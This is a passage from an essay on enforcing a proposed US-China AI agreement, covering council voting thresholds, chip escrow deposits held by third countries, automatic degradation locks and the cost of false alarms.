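The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues creates a Council that begins with only the United States and China. If the accused country were excluded from the decision, its rival would be the sole judge, and neither country is likely to accept that. In a larger council that works by consensus, a single ally could block punishment even if the accused had no vote. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights for serious breaches of the EU's basic values, but only if all the other members agree that the breach exists. When Poland and Hungary both faced this procedure, each promised to protect the other.

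Moving to a two-thirds majority helps more than excluding the accused state from the vote. In a council of nine, a finding takes six votes whether or not the accused votes, because two thirds of eight rounds up to six. Exclusion would still make the decision look fairer. But a vote can't make other governments impose a costly penalty, so negotiators might also want the powerful state to put something at risk beforehand.

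Patell and Guest, researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked for ways to do this. They asked how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but some of their ideas would also apply to chip tampering. They call these ideas speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to them today.

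The first is escrow, which works like the forfeitable deposits suggested earlier as an alternative to broad sanctions. A country that gets its deposit back on a fixed date can wait until then and cheat. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips as the deposit. A country could keep many of its chips abroad indefinitely and use them over the internet, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation.

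The deposit would have to be large. If the model is worth $1 billion, as in the earlier deposit example, inspectors again catch four violations in five, and the host seizes the chips in 90% of those cases, then the chips must be worth more than $1.39 billion. That is about 44,400 H100s at the price used by Scher and colleagues. For a model worth $100 billion, the deposit rises to 4.4 million H100s, nearly 30% of the world's AI computing power in January 2026. Patell and Guest add that powerful AI could make its owner so rich that a deposit that looks enormous today would later seem trivial. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical treasures.

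The host also has to be willing to act. A small country holding American chips would face the kind of pressure that led the Dutch government to suspend its Nexperia order within two months of issuing it. The owner might even take the chips back by force, so Patell and Guest would let the host destroy them as soon as it noticed a violation. They don't explain how to find a host that both Washington and Beijing would trust.

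Patell and Guest's second mechanism, automatic degradation, takes the decision away from the host. Evidence of a violation would trigger a lock on valuable assets, such as a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. They compare this to snapback, since the penalty follows unless somebody stops it. But an enemy might forge the evidence, and the state could build new systems without the lock. They suggest that building such systems could also trigger the penalty, though inspectors would first have to find them.

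False alarms make it hard to decide how severe the penalty should be. If the penalty were automatic destruction of the chips, and inspectors had a 2% chance each year of mistaking a bad repair for sabotage, an honest state with $1.39 billion of chips at risk could expect to lose an average of $28 million a year. Locking the chips for 40 days instead would be much safer for that state, because each false alarm would cost it about $85 million, at $2 per chip per hour. But a loss of that size would not deter a government from training a model worth $1 billion.

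Negotiators could combine a short automatic lock with a vote on forfeiture. The chips would lock on the day of the alarm, and the host would keep them unless six of the eight uninvolved council members voted within 40 days to release them. The accused would need six members on its side instead of three. But three hostile members could make an innocent state lose its chips, so a great power would accept this rule only if it trusted most of the council.
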